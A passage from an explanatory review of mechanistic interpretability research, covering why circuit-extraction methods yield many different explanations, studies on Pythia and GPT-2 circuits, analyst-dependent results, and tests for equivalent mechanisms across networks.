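- Report its uncertainty.
- Check that it does better than the same method applied to a randomized network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also distinguishes two reasons for finding many explanations. Sometimes there are too few observations to choose among them, and restricting which explanations are allowed helps. At other times the network contains several pathways, each of which can produce the behavior on its own. This case requires more targeted interventions, and the correct answer may be that there is no single pathway.

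Another reply is to make the criteria stricter. The simplest rule is to prefer the smallest circuit, but this did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and it is hard to justify rejecting a quite different explanation because it needs one more neuron. They consider it more promising to require that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states, including those in parts of the network it leaves out, or that it pass several independent kinds of test. Such requirements would shrink the set of explanations, but nobody has shown that they reduce it to one.

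### Different circuits, one mechanism?

The different circuits might also be incomplete views of the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models always had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, but the prompts used tokens from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, plus a mixed control.

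For each model, they extracted three circuits per condition, 75 in all. The method goes through the connections between attention heads and feedforward layers one at a time. It replaces each connection's values with those from a prompt in which the repeated sequence has been destroyed, and removes the connection if the output hardly changes.

The circuits differed a great deal. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three circuits from the same band. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which might suggest that the model handles rare and common words differently.

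Makou and colleagues then tested whether the extra connections were specific to their band. In the largest model, they started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. This raised accuracy by 0.756 in that condition and by 0.733 in the others, while adding the same number of random connections raised it by only 0.010. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. The extraction method apparently selects among interchangeable routes. The tests can detect a difference in mechanism, since they found one on a separate task designed to require two different mechanisms.

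Some of the supporting evidence is weaker. In models above 70 million parameters, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. But their average accuracies were between 0.88 and 0.96, and two equally accurate circuits in this range would agree on 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were independent. Makou and colleagues also replaced the model's hidden vector at the last position with one from a prompt in another band, and the output almost always followed the replacement. In late layers, this would happen under any mechanism, because the vector there already encodes the answer. The best evidence for a single mechanism is therefore that the added connections help all bands almost equally.

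### How much depends on the analyst

Makou and colleagues mostly used one extraction method and varied the prompts, whereas Mahale (2026) varied the method in *Explanation Multiplicity*. Mahale examines whether circuits could support the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. That use would require two competent analysts to reach compatible conclusions.

GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices, such as how to score connections, what to replace them with and how to measure success, using only options from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how large the circuit was.

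Two randomly chosen combinations of choices led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behavior to early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) attributed it to late layers. The measure of success was the most influential single choice, but even when both combinations used the same measure, they disagreed 59.4% of the time.

Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and only the layers they pointed to, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. So the circuits contained information about the model, but not enough for two analysts to rely on getting the same answer.

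Mahale presents the study as evidence that different circuits are not interchangeable. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections. Pairs also agreed barely more than chance on which examples they got right, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The two studies conflict less than this suggests. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits that small were right on only about half of the examples. When circuits don't reproduce a behavior, their disagreement is not evidence that the behavior has several good explanations. In models with more than 70 million parameters, Makou and colleagues' circuits all recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

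Still, agreement remained close to chance among Mahale's larger and more accurate circuits, which made few errors and made them on different examples. Circuits can therefore share their most important connections and still fail on different inputs. This may be acceptable in a general account of how a model copies text, but it is a more serious problem when the explanation has to cover an individual decision.

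### Grouping equivalent explanations

Uniqueness theorems for weights avoid this kind of problem by treating weights that differ only by a trivial symmetry as the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, similarly propose treating two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition lets researchers ask whether two networks run the same algorithm without first describing the algorithm.

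Their test creates variants of each network by changing components that do not affect its behavior on the task, and checks whether a network's hidden representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. The score is 1 if both are equally likely to be closer, and 0 if the network's own variant is always closer. Using many variants is meant to average out differences in representation that are unrelated to the algorithm, like those in Braun and colleagues' linear networks.

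Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built transformers by hand for six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

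For the task with John and Mary, models in the same family resembled each other closely, with average scores of 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.92 for Pythia. Between the families, the average was only 0.13, which matches earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, analyzing Pythia-160M could replace analyzing Pythia-2.8B.

To make the variants, however, one must already know which components are irrelevant. For the language models, Sun and Toneva used published circuits to identify them. If those circuits depend on the analyst's choices as much as Mahale found, the judgment that two models are equivalent may depend on those choices too. Under this definition, equivalence also depends on how much detail an explanation includes. An explanation that states only the overall function is true of every network that computes it, so at that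 level all such networks are equivalent.

### What carries over to large language models

The result on final hidden vectors applies most directly to language models, which generally end with a linear output layer. The proof of layerwise equivariance does not cover skip connections, and identifiability is unproved for complete transformers. A small experiment with attention fits the predicted pattern, though. In an image autoencoder with eight attention heads, mirroring the image made two heads exchange their attention patterns.

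The known symmetries of transformers also limit which measurements can be meaningful. In models with RMSNorm, rotating the residual stream can preserve the function, so the function does not fix the meaning of a single coordinate of the stream. Such a rotation leaves dot products between residual-stream vectors unchanged. Inside an attention head, the function can at most determine the scores between queries and keys, not the keys themselves, so comparing models by the geometry of their keys can give a wide range of answers.

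The evidence on circuits comes from narrow tasks and models far smaller than current ones. Exhaustive searches like Méloux and colleagues' are impossible in large models, so their counts cannot be extrapolated to language models. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, a single extraction still cannot distinguish the connections a behavior needs from those the search happened to keep. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that most runs select.

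They also recommend testing exactly the connections in the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this more lenient test raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points, so a circuit missing most of the connections it needs can look almost complete.
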